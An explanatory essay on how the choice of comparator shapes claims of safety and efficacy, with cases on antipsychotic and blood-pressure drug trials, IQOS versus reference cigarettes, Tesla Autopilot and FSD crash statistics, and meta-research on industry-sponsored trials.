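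The dose of the older drug could change how much safer a new drug appears. Suppose 20% of patients develop a movement disorder on the new drug, 25% on a moderate dose of haloperidol and 50% on a high dose. The new drug then reduces the risk by 20% compared with the moderate dose and by 60% compared with the high one. If the extra haloperidol relieves no more symptoms, the high-dose trial will still show the two drugs working equally well, so readers cannot tell from the effectiveness results that the dose was too high. A fixed dose adds to the problem because doctors cannot lower it when a patient starts to shake, as they could in ordinary practice.

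The high doses probably exaggerated a real difference in movement disorders. Geddes and colleagues pooled 52 trials in a paper published in the *BMJ* in 2000. They found that when the older drug's dose was equivalent to 12 mg of haloperidol a day or less, the newer drugs had no advantage in symptom relief or overall tolerability, though they still caused fewer movement disorders.

One defence of such doses is that they were customary when the companies planned the trials. Where that is true, the comparison was relevant to patients then taking 20 mg a day. The defence weakens as prescribing changes, because a patient who would now start on a much smaller dose cannot expect the reduction that the old trials reported.

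Other trials gave patients too little of the comparator. The James Lind Library commentary cites tests of newer arthritis drugs against inadequate doses of older ones. It also mentions trials that compared a drug given intravenously with a poorly absorbed drug taken by mouth, so much of the oral drug never reached the bloodstream.

### Atenolol and the question of first choice

Even at a proper dose, a comparator may be a drug that doctors should not choose first. *Industry-Funded Trials Often Use Improper Comparators, JAMA Editorial Says* (2006), in the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet, reports that Bruce Psaty, Noel Weiss and Curt Furberg criticised four large trials of newer blood-pressure drugs. Three of the trials used atenolol, a beta blocker, as the comparator. The critics argued that a company wanting its drug to be the first choice should have tested it against a low-dose thiazide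 diuretic, a cheap type of drug that makes the body shed salt and water.

The critics relied mainly on ALLHAT, a US National Institutes of Health trial that they said had established diuretics as the best first treatment. Pfizer's ASCOT trial compared the company's amlodipine with atenolol and ended early because fewer patients died on amlodipine. The critics said this did not show whether amlodipine was a good first choice, or which drug to add when a diuretic alone was not enough. They also objected that about 45% of the atenolol group did not take a diuretic, and so did not get the best available treatment.

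Furberg had chaired ALLHAT's steering committee, so he was defending his own trial's conclusion. In the sponsors' defence, nobody could have used ALLHAT's results to design the four company trials, because all four had begun before it reported in December 2002. The James Lind Library commentary nevertheless lists atenolol among its examples of a poor comparator, on the ground that research had shown it to be inferior to a low-dose diuretic. The criticism is strongest when applied to how the results were later used. By 2006 Pfizer was citing ASCOT and a reanalysis of ALLHAT to argue that amlodipine's label should describe it as no worse than diuretics, although ASCOT had not compared amlodipine with a diuretic as first treatment.

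Sponsors can also point to regulatory practice. A company generally has to show that its drug works, but not that it beats the best drug on the market. According to the James Lind Library commentary, only half of 100 successful US applications for new drugs between 2000 and 2010 used available data comparing the drug's effectiveness with that of others. Some researchers accept any comparator that appears in a national prescribing handbook, even if clinical guidelines do not support it. Furberg told Pink Sheet that the FDA should have the power to reject a trial design, which implies that he thought it lacked that power. Regulatory practice is a good explanation of why a company might choose atenolol lawfully and in good faith, but doctors still cannot learn from the result which drug to prescribe first.

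### Heated tobacco and the reference cigarette

Philip Morris International's IQOS is an electric device that heats a short stick of tobacco to about 350°C without burning it. The company's laboratory tests compared its vapour with the smoke of a reference cigarette, which manufacturers produce for research in large, uniform batches. The University of Kentucky has supplied reference cigarettes to companies, universities and government laboratories since 1968 (*Information on the cooperative agreement*, 2014). The IQOS tests used the 3R4F, a model that dates from 2006. A newer model, the 1R6F, is replacing it because 3R4F stocks are low (Morton, Blake and Wagner, *Comparison of 1R6F and 3R4F smoke and tobacco filler HPHC means*, 2021). The university designed the 1R6F to resemble cigarettes on the US market (*Concept of characterization and certification of the 1R6F reference cigarette*, 2017).

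Few comparators are so well documented. Another laboratory can obtain the same cigarette and repeat the measurement, which was impossible with the Pittsburgh helmets. But such a test only compares a product's emissions with those of a cigarette. If cigarette smoke contains 100 units of a toxic chemical, a heated product 20 and a third product 2, the maker of the heated product can truthfully report an 80% reduction, even though someone who switched to it from the third product would take in ten times as much of the chemical.

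The FDA's *Technical Project Lead Review of MRTPA(s)* (2026) covers tests of 108 harmful or potentially harmful chemicals. Of these, 107 were undetectable, too scarce to measure or less abundant than in cigarette smoke. Apart from nicotine and a related compound, the reductions ranged from 47% to 99.9% per stick and from 20% to 99.8% per unit of nicotine. The comparison per unit of nicotine matters because people may use more sticks to get the amount of nicotine they want.

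A list of chemicals that researchers know from cigarettes is better for finding what a new product lacks than what it adds. When Philip Morris searched more broadly, it found 80 chemicals at higher levels in IQOS vapour than in 3R4F smoke. A later computer-based study raised the number of chemicals in the vapour that might damage DNA or cause cancer from 23 to 36. These are predictions from chemical structure and existing data. Only 10 of the 80 measured quantities were likely to be within a factor of five of the true value. The company calculated that the increase in the suspect chemicals amounted to 0.15% of the vapour's particulate matter. That is a small share, but it does not settle the risk, because chemicals differ greatly in potency.

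### Why the FDA allowed one claim and refused another

Philip Morris asked the FDA for permission to say that switching completely from cigarettes to IQOS "presents less risk of harm than continuing to smoke cigarettes". It also asked to say that switching completely significantly reduces the body's exposure to harmful or potentially harmful chemicals. In July 2020 the agency refused the first claim and allowed the second.

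The two claims use the same comparator but fall under different legal standards. To claim reduced risk, a company must demonstrate that the product, as people actually use it, significantly reduces disease among users and benefits the health of the whole population. To claim reduced exposure, it must show the lower exposure and an expected benefit to the population, and persuade the agency that later studies are reasonably likely to find a substantial reduction in disease or death. It does not need long-term studies of disease for this claim.

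People who switched completely to IQOS took in less of the measured chemicals. In four five-day studies, their exposure fell about as much as that of people who stopped smoking, and two 90-day studies found lower exposure to 15 chemicals. There was much less evidence on disease. The FDA's *Scientific Review of Modified Risk Tobacco Product Application* notes that the company had no long-term data on disease, and that biological signs of possible harm barely changed over 90 days in any group, including people who had stopped smoking. The 90-day studies were therefore too short to reveal a benefit from IQOS. A six-month study found some differences, but their medical importance was unclear. The FDA also considered the proposed claims too broad, because cigarettes cause many diseases and the relationship between consumption and risk varies among them.

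On 17 April 2026 the FDA renewed the exposure claim for five years with the same wording (*Modified Risk Granted Orders*). It has still not authorised a claim of reduced risk. Philip Morris had also asked to remove three health warnings from IQOS packaging. The FDA declined for now, reasoning that removing them would imply that IQOS could not cause the diseases they name, a claim that would need a new application and more evidence.

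The evidence had become more mixed since 2020. Of 71 newer laboratory and animal studies and reviews, 13 found that IQOS was at least as harmful as cigarettes on one or more outcomes. Two studies exposed mice to IQOS for six months and found emphysema-like lung damage comparable with that from cigarette smoke. Both had serious weaknesses, including few images and no sign that the analysts were blinded to each mouse's exposure. The FDA's lead reviewer decided that these studies did not outweigh the large reductions in known toxic chemicals. That judgement about what is likely is defensible, but long-term human data are still missing. An import ban kept IQOS off the US market from late 2021 until March 2025, and the company never did its planned two-year study of users.

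### Cigarettes as the relevant comparator

Philip Morris has a good answer to the complaint that cigarettes are too easy a comparator. It says its product, IQOS, is for people who smoke them. Philip Morris International's *FDA Authorizes Marketing of IQOS as a Modified Risk Tobacco Product* (2020) called IQOS "a better choice for adults who would otherwise continue smoking". In a later company survey of US users, 91.6% had smoked in the 30 days before they started using IQOS. The FDA gives the same reason for using cigarettes as its comparator. Cigarettes are the most relevant comparator for a smoker who would otherwise keep smoking and who switches completely.

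In the same survey, 48.8% of current users had not switched completely and still smoked cigarettes. A 12-month company trial found no statistically significant difference in any measured exposure between people who used both products and those who only smoked. The claim's wording is accurate on this point, since it specifies complete switching, but the reduction it describes does not apply to about half of current users.

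Other comparators give less favourable results. In a 12-month company analysis, people who mainly used IQOS had lower exposure than smokers, but the reduction was smaller than among people who had quit. Most signs of possible harm were better in quitters than in smokers, whereas IQOS users differed little from smokers. The groups came from separate studies, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Members of the FDA's advisory committee also said that the US tobacco market had changed since 2020, and that alternatives to cigarettes seemed to appeal more to younger adults and non-smokers than to older smokers. For someone who would otherwise use no tobacco, the reduction relative to cigarettes is irrelevant, and IQOS is probably about as addictive as cigarettes. The 2026 FDA order requires the company to study whether people who use other tobacco products understand that exposure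 is lower only in comparison with cigarettes.

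## Fleet averages and before-and-after records

Riddell, Merck and Philip Morris each had to choose a specific comparison product, and critics could attack the choice. A company can avoid that by comparing its product with the average of everything in use, or with the product's own record before a change. But both methods leave a lot of room for confounding.

Tesla has relied on both fleet averages and before-and-after records in its claims about driver assistance. Its Autopilot system combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles turns, traffic lights and city streets. With either system, the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over.

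### The 40% drop after Autosteer

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and found no defect. In its closing report, NHTSA (2017) added that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the line on Twitter the same day (Fortune, 2017).

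Tesla had supplied mileages and airbag deployments for 43,781 cars from model years 2014 to 2016. Some had Autosteer when they were sold, and others received it later as a software update, so many of the same cars could supply both halves of the comparison. The agency added up the airbag crashes and the miles on each side of the installation and divided:

- Before: 86 crashes / 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles
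- After: 192 crashes / 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

That is a relative risk of 0.61, or a 39% reduction. The agency noted that "after" meant all miles in a car with Autosteer, whether or not the driver was using it. It published the two rates in a chart but not the crash counts or mileages, so outsiders could not check the calculation.

Those numbers come from Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The firm, a small data-analysis company in Maryland, asked the agency for the data in February 2017 and sued for them in June. The agency told the firm only after it sued that it had refused the request, saying that release could harm Tesla's competitive position. The firm received the data 641 days after its request. It declared no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors and no outside funding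 for the work.

### The missing miles

The agency asked for each car's mileage at installation, but Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. When the two readings matched, Quality Control Systems Corp. inferred that they gave the true mileage at installation. Only 5,714 cars, or 13%, had complete records by this measure. For another 8,881 cars, the readings differed, and the agency left out the miles driven between them. Another 14,260 cars had no earlier reading. The agency counted no miles before installation for these cars but still counted their 15 airbag crashes from that period.

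| Mileage records | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after | Change in crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 | +59% |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 | −55% |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 | – |
| Neither reading (Autosteer assumed from new) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 | – |
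| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 | −39% |

Eighteen of the 86 earlier crashes were counted without matching miles, which inflated the "before" rate. Excluding the two groups with no earlier miles shrinks the 39% reduction to about 11%.

Even the 11% depends on the cars with a gap in their records. Their missing miles were 2.6 times the miles the agency counted before installation. The crash rate in this group rose by about 61% if all the missing miles were driven before installation, and fell by about 77% if they were all driven after it. The firm found that the gaps were concentrated among cars with the fewest recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that the agency undercounted miles driven before installation more than miles driven after it.

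In the cars with complete records, the rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. Based on 96 crashes, the approximate confidence interval for the increase is 4% to 143%. In the firm's own statistical model, which allowed for mileage, the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after installation.

This is poor evidence that Autosteer causes crashes. In the model, driving further also made a crash less likely, which the firm took as a possible sign that even the complete records were unreliable. The data may also leave out cars that crashed beyond repair before Autosteer became available. Of the 86 cars with an earlier airbag crash, 83 were still on the road afterwards, a surprisingly high number. If wrecked cars are missing from the data, the "before" crash rate is too low, and a later rise may not be real.

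Even perfect mileage records would not have separated Autosteer's effect from that of other changes to the cars. Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles were driven without them. The Drive points out that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had credited such features with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions, about as much as the agency found for Autosteer. The agency could have used cars of the same models that never had Autopilot to estimate how much of the drop would have happened anyway, but it did not ask for data on them. By May 2018 it was calling its calculation "cursory". After the reanalysis, it told Autocar only that it was reviewing the work with interest.

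### Nine times safer than the average car

Starting in 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average number of miles between crashes. According to Hareyan in Torque News, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot for the third quarter of 2025, against a US average of one per 702,000. Miles per crash is the inverse of the crash rate, so nine times the distance is a relative risk of 0.11, but the two figures differ in much more than the use of Autopilot.

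Road type makes a large difference because drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) is the best-known attempt to correct for this. It compares Autopilot with manually driven Teslas that had emergency braking and similar safety features switched on, rather than with the US average. Over the 11 quarters to March 2021, the crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot.

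A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. A separate study filmed about 3,500 American drivers in their own cars and found that crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall used these figures to estimate what both crash rates would be if 28% of the miles were on freeways, as in the larger study. For early 2021, this adjustment raised the Autopilot rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles and the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5. Over all 11 quarters, it reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot did slightly worse than manual driving.

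Driver age also affects comparisons between Teslas and the general public. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 0.7% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers. Drivers under 25 crashed almost three times as often per mile as those aged 40 to 54. Correcting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The correction applies equally to Autopilot and manual driving, so it doesn't change the 10% gap between them.

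The 10% figure is rough. It assumes that Tesla drivers, like others, crash twice as often off freeways as on them, and the data on where they used Autopilot came largely from around Boston. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before they change lanes or leave a freeway, so some of the riskiest moments count as manual driving, and the adjustment does not correct for this.

Vehicle age distorts any comparison between Teslas and the US average, though Goodall did not have to correct for it because both groups in that study were Teslas. The average US vehicle is about 12.8 years old and the average Tesla about 4.1, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved*. Many older cars of any make lack automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes.

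The definition of a crash can matter more than any of these. Tesla counted events in which an airbag or another active restraint, such as a seat-belt tightener, deployed. Per 100 million miles, drivers in the study of 3,500 had 27 airbag crashes, 668 crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police, and 2,602 crashes of every kind. They therefore averaged 3.7 million miles between airbag crashes but 38,000 miles between crashes of any kind. Goodall decided that Tesla's threshold was too unclear for any direct comparison with national rates.

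Finally, drivers often take over just before impact. Tesla attributes a crash to its system if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. If a driver takes over eight seconds before a collision, the crash counts as manual driving, which lowers the system's crash rate and raises the rate for manual driving. Federal rules require companies to report crashes in which such a system was active within 30 seconds of impact. A longer window also includes crashes in which the system played no part. When a driver's intervention prevents a crash, no crash is counted against the system, so the figures measure the car and driver together.

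### A baseline that changed in January 2023

Tesla also changed its manual baseline. Until early 2021, it reported manual driving in two categories, with and without active safety features. In January 2023, it replaced its past reports with versions that used a single category for all driving without Autopilot. Tesla said it had removed duplicate records and events in which no restraint had deployed. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared the new versions with archived copies.

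The Autopilot rates changed little on average, but the new manual rate was close to the old rate for driving without safety features. This is odd because emergency braking turns on every time a Tesla starts, and a survey of other makes found 93% of such systems turned on. In 8 of 11 quarters, the new combined rate was higher than both of the old rates. An average of the two could not be higher than both unless the underlying counts had also changed. Goodall considered several explanations, including that Tesla had left out some crashes and miles recorded with safety features active, but could not confirm any of them.

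For the same cars on the same roads, the average Autopilot rate over the 11 quarters up to March 2021 was 43% below the old baseline with safety features and 62% below the new one.

### Tesla's reports since November 2025

In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate, much fuller reports on FSD. The first showed 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5.1 million miles, compared with a US average of one per 698,781 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla now defines a major collision, separates highways from other roads, explains its five-second rule and counts crashes regardless of fault.

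It also gives three baselines. The figures below cover North America over 12 months and come from Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, which covered the October 2026 update. The last column divides FSD's distance by each baseline's.

| | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| FSD | 6,006,200 | – |
| Manual Tesla with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.0 times |
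| Manual Tesla without them (before 2014) | 845,915 | 7.1 times |
| Estimated US average | 660,164 | 9.1 times |

Tesla advertises that its cars using FSD go nine times as far between major collisions as the US average. But newer Teslas driven manually already go three times as far as that average, so only the remaining factor of three could be due to FSD. A Tesla owner deciding whether to switch FSD on needs the threefold figure, though the ninefold one might interest someone trading in an average old car for a Tesla with FSD.

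The US average remains the most disputed baseline. Tesla calculates it from the miles driven by all US vehicles and a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It chose this sample because broader police data consist mostly of property-damage crashes, and fatal crashes are too narrow a measure. But many cars need towing after crashes that do not set off an airbag. A May 2026 Reuters investigation, reprinted by Telegraph India as *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, found that this mismatch inflated the claimed advantage about threefold, although the same federal data identified the airbag crashes. Electrek reported that Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher, used airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison and got a figure of roughly three times safer, instead of the ten times that Tesla executives had claimed.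 If the same factor applies to the October figures, manually driven Teslas do about as well as the average US vehicle, despite being much newer.

Tesla bases parts of the US average on its own data. Federal sources don't separate highway crashes from others the way Tesla does, so Tesla applies the split from its own manually driven fleet. It also estimates the US rate of minor collisions from its own fleet. Anything unusual about how Tesla owners drive therefore affects the baseline that should represent everyone else.

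Tesla concedes that its assumptions could make the US average too high or too low. An estimated 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police, which makes the average driver look safer and biases the comparison against Tesla. The company's main reply is that the most direct and valid comparison is within its own fleet, where the same sensors record both groups, and that the US average is only supporting evidence.

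That deals well with crash definitions and much of the age problem, but it doesn't account for where, when and by whom FSD is used. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025), an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that people use FSD on easier miles. By some accounts, for example, it switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Owners who pay for FSD may also be more careful or live in places with better roads. Koopman adds that a car can be too badly damaged to transmit its data, so the worst crashes may be missing, and that Tesla publishes no separate count of deaths. He concludes that the report shows nothing useful about FSD's safety in practice.

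Tesla has since released data that address part of this criticism. Its *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application for European approval, compares FSD with manual driving on each type of road. Highways made up 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 and 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. Major collisions were still less frequent with FSD on every type of road, by 69% on arterial roads, 50% on urban collector roads and 40% on local roads.

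These reductions held up better than Autopilot's did when Goodall allowed for road type. Differences unrelated to FSD could still explain them, but those differences would need to make the manual miles on local roads about 1.7 times as risky to account for the 40% and 3.2 times as risky to account for the 69%. Road type alone accounted for a factor of about 1.6 in Goodall's comparison, so other differences might plausibly explain the smaller reduction but would have to be unusually large to explain the bigger one. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult manoeuvres, and describes the results as associations, not proof of cause. It also limited the FSD side to cars with its Hardware 4 computer but describes no such limit for the manual side, which may therefore include older cars.

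Early European results use a baseline from the same countries and period. EVwire reported 12 collisions in 102.1 million km driven with FSD by September 2026, and 627 in 1,295.7 million km driven manually. The manual rate is 4.1 times as high, but with only 12 FSD collisions, the true ratio could be from about 2.3 to 7.3. Two months earlier, Tesla's figure was 5.2, according to zecar.

Changes in where people drive also complicate comparisons over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that crashes with FSD are growing faster than its mileage. But Tesla's overall figure improved from 5.1 to 6.0 million miles per major collision between November 2025 and October 2026. Over the same period, the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%, by the newsletter's count. This shift would worsen the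 overall rate even if FSD had become no more dangerous on any road.

Outsiders cannot repeat Tesla's calculations. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* reports that in its crash reports to the US regulator, Tesla withholds the description of the crash and the software version as confidential. Of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's methods for Reuters, 10 called the statistics misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026) reported that Tesla has presented its statistics to European regulators, including a claim that FSD could save 32,000 lives. That estimate assumes that Teslas with FSD would replace every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles. The Dutch authorities approved FSD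 in April 2026, after 18 months of assessment. In the United States, the road safety agency referred Reuters' questions about the safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment and has taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

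## How often sponsors' comparisons favour the sponsor

The Revolution helmet, Vioxx and Autopilot became well known because somebody disputed the claims made for them. Disputed cases can show how a comparator distorts a result, but not how often this happens. To find out, medical researchers have collected large numbers of trials and compared the results by who paid for them. In most of these counts, a product did better more often when its maker funded the trial. It is much harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of comparator.

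### Trials with a single sponsor

A company that pays for a trial alone can choose the comparator and its dose without the agreement of the rival that makes it. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (Lathyris et al., 2010) examined 577 trials from 2006 that involved the 15 companies with the most registered trials. Of these, 82% had only one company sponsor. In 67%, all the treatments compared belonged to one company, often because the comparator was a placebo or another dose of the same drug. Only 18 trials with two or more company sponsors compared different companies' drugs.

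Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, studied trials that compared active treatments with each other. They took a random half of the trial reports listed in the PubMed database for 2011 and kept the 319 such trials with at least 100 participants. Companies funded 182 of them, which enrolled 82% of the participants. Most of the 319 trials compared products from different companies, but both companies helped fund the trial in only three cases. The odds of a result in favour of the experimental treatment were 2.8 times as high with industry funding (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

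The type of trial also mattered. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new treatment is worse than the comparator by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. Of the 57 company-funded trials that used this design or the similar equivalence design, 55 succeeded (96%), compared with 20 of the 28 other trials of this kind (71%). A company may choose the design because it already has good evidence that the two drugs perform alike, so a high success rate is not suspicious in itself. But a generous margin or too low a dose of the comparator also makes success easier.

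### What an odds ratio of 20 means

Many of these counts give odds ratios, which can look much larger than relative risks. The odds of a favourable result are the number of favourable trials divided by the number of the rest. Yaphe and colleagues, for example, counted drug trials in five medical journals and found positive results in 181 of 209 trials with industry funding and in 62 of 96 without it.

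- Odds with industry funding: 181 / 28 = 6.5
- Odds without: 62 / 34 = 1.8
- Odds ratio: about 3.5

As percentages, the same results are 87% and 65%, a relative risk of only 1.34.

Two of the best-known reviews seem to disagree because one reports an odds ratio and the other reports relative risks. A review published in 2003 combined 18 comparisons, seven of them from cost-effectiveness studies, and found an odds ratio of 4.05 for outcomes that favoured the sponsor (2.98 to 5.51). Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which covers 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, gives a relative risk of 1.27 for favourable results on effectiveness (1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 for favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 65% of independently funded studies are favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 implies that 88% of sponsored ones are, which is a relative risk of 1.36, close to Cochrane's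 figures.

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) reports a much larger odds ratio. The study analysed 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a different drug. In trials of two statins, it counted the newer one as the test drug. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were 20.16 times as high when its maker paid for the trial as when another company did (confidence interval 4.37 to 92.98).

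What that means in practice depends on how often the test drug wins when another company pays. The table uses three invented values.

| Test drug wins when another company pays (invented) | Test drug wins when its maker pays | Range from the confidence interval | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 19% to 83% | 10.3 |
| 20% | 83% | 52% to 96% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 95% | 81% to 99% | 1.9 |

Bero and colleagues generally counted a result as favourable if it was statistically significant, and a modest change in the measured effect can make a result significant. An odds ratio of 20 therefore does not mean that companies exaggerate a drug's effect 20-fold. The confidence interval is so wide because 95 trials are few for this kind of analysis. In some subgroups, no trial with one type of funding had a favourable outcome, which makes the estimated odds ratio infinite.

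The figure also does not compare companies with independent researchers. When Bero and colleagues compared the industry-funded trials with all the others, they found no significant difference. This would be expected if each company's trials tend to favour its own drug, because the results of trials funded by the test drug's maker and by its rivals would partly cancel out. The comparison is also less clear because 70 of the 192 trials did not disclose their funding, and some of those may have received company money.

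### The same drugs with different winners

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics. Two physicians read 30 abstracts with the drugs' names and doses masked and judged which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30, it was the sponsor's. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions under different sponsors. Companies' investment in good drugs cannot explain this, because two competing drugs cannot each be better than the other. However, the rating scale had no middle score, so a sponsor's drug could be rated as favoured even when the abstract described the two as about equal and mentioned only minor advantages.

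Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for signs of an unfair comparison, many of which concerned the dose. Some trials by risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg of the drug a day. Competitors' trials consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12 mg, although studies from the mid-1990s had shown that doses above 8 mg cause more movement disorders without working better. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. Researchers rarely reported whether they had excluded patients who had already failed to improve on the older drug. Including such patients would put that drug at a disadvantage against any new one. Two non-inferiority trials used a margin so wide that a drug could pass with little more than 60% of the comparator's effect. Heres and colleagues stress that they have no proof that any of this changed the results.

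*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) measured the sponsor's influence with the comparator held fixed. The study covers 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In many cases, trials with different funders had tested the same pair of drugs. Wyeth, for instance, was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

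The estimate is a difference between two differences:

Sponsorship effect = (drug − comparator, with the drug's maker involved) − (drug − comparator, without its maker)

Oostrom examined 25 such comparisons between two antidepressants. When a drug's maker was involved in the trial, an average of 64.7% of patients responded to its drug and 59.7% to the other. When the maker was not involved, the averages were 56.7% and 58.3%. The same drugs therefore led by 5 percentage points with the maker's involvement and trailed by 1.6 without it, a sponsorship effect of 6.6 points.

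Across all the trials, including those with placebos, the sponsorship effect was 0.17 standard deviations, or 49% of the average advantage that treatments had over the placebo or the less effective drug. Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs under different sponsors, so neither a better product nor a weaker rival can explain the effect. Selective choice of outcomes is also unlikely to explain it, because the analysis used a standard outcome for each type of drug.

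The effect was larger for drug pairs that only companies had tested (83% of the average advantage) than for pairs with at least one trial free of company involvement (39%). Both figures are imprecise, but they are consistent with the statin result, where the clearest contrast was between companies with opposing interests.

### Unpublished trials, weak comparators and better drugs

When trials compare the same two drugs, the remaining sponsorship effect must come from how companies ran their trials or which ones they published. Oostrom found that dose, trial length and most patient characteristics differed little between funders. Together these factors explained about 4% of the effect, though the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%.

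Oostrom found more evidence of selective publication. Trials were more likely to be published if they favoured a drug whose maker was involved, and this link was much weaker for other drugs. Adding the 77 unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the sponsorship effect by about 20%. If each of them represents four unpublished trials, the reduction is about 50%. If the data, including these 77, cover only a quarter of the trials that took place, it is about 90%. Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect, but the 90% figure depends on using 77 known trials to represent more than a thousand unobserved ones.

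A rule change gives that conclusion some support. Since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients, which makes trials harder to hide. The sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations before the change to about 0.07 afterwards, although other disclosure rules were also becoming stricter. Rejection by journals seems to explain few of the missing trials. *Reporting bias in medical research* cites a follow-up of 124 unpublished studies, of which journals had rejected only six.

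Sponsors choose weaker comparators. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that 60% of industry-sponsored trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, used a placebo or no treatment as the comparator, while 21% of publicly sponsored trials did. In Oostrom's data, a drug's comparators were on average 0.13 standard deviations less effective in trials that its maker sponsored.

In the psychiatric trials, there is little sign that the choice of comparator explains the sponsorship effect. The effect was 0.177 standard deviations when Oostrom compared results for the same drug across trials whose comparators could differ, and 0.183 when the trials had to test exactly the same combination of drugs. If weak comparators caused much of the effect, it should have shrunk when the comparators were held fixed. The margins of error are wide enough that they could still make a moderate contribution.

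That result concerns the sponsor's choice of comparator drug in psychiatric trials. In statin trials, the dose may matter more. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 trials of how well statins lower cholesterol, almost all of which compared non-equivalent doses. A count that records only drug names will miss these differences in dose.

Part of the gap in simpler counts probably arises because companies test better drugs. Before any adjustment for the drug, sponsored treatments in Oostrom's data did better by 0.38 standard deviations, about twice the difference found when the same drug was tested under different funders. Some of that extra gap is an artefact of counting placebos as unsponsored treatments, but companies also tended to test more effective drugs than governments and universities did. Cochrane's figures pool studies of many different products, so they cannot separate the effect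 of bias from the effect of companies choosing better drugs to test.

### Why quality checks miss the comparator

There is also good evidence that the methods of industry-funded studies are at least as sound as those of other studies. Of the 13 studies the 2003 review found that compared the quality of research methods by source of funding, none found industry-funded work worse and four found it better. Cochrane likewise found no difference in how researchers randomised patients, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or reported outcomes. Industry-sponsored studies had satisfactory blinding 1.25 times as often as the others.

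These findings are evidence against the idea that companies get favourable results through careless work. Good methods still matter within company research. Bero and colleagues found that statin trials with adequate blinding were less likely to favour the test drug, but the sponsor's identity made a large difference even after they adjusted for blinding.

A standard quality check assesses whether a trial gives an unbiased answer about the treatments the researchers compared, but not whether those treatments and doses were worth comparing. A trial of a new antipsychotic against 20 mg of haloperidol could pass every item, and so could VIGOR, which had no placebo group.

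The checks also don't cover how authors interpret their results. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in industry-sponsored studies (relative risk 0.83), so someone who reads only the conclusions may get a more favourable impression than the data support.

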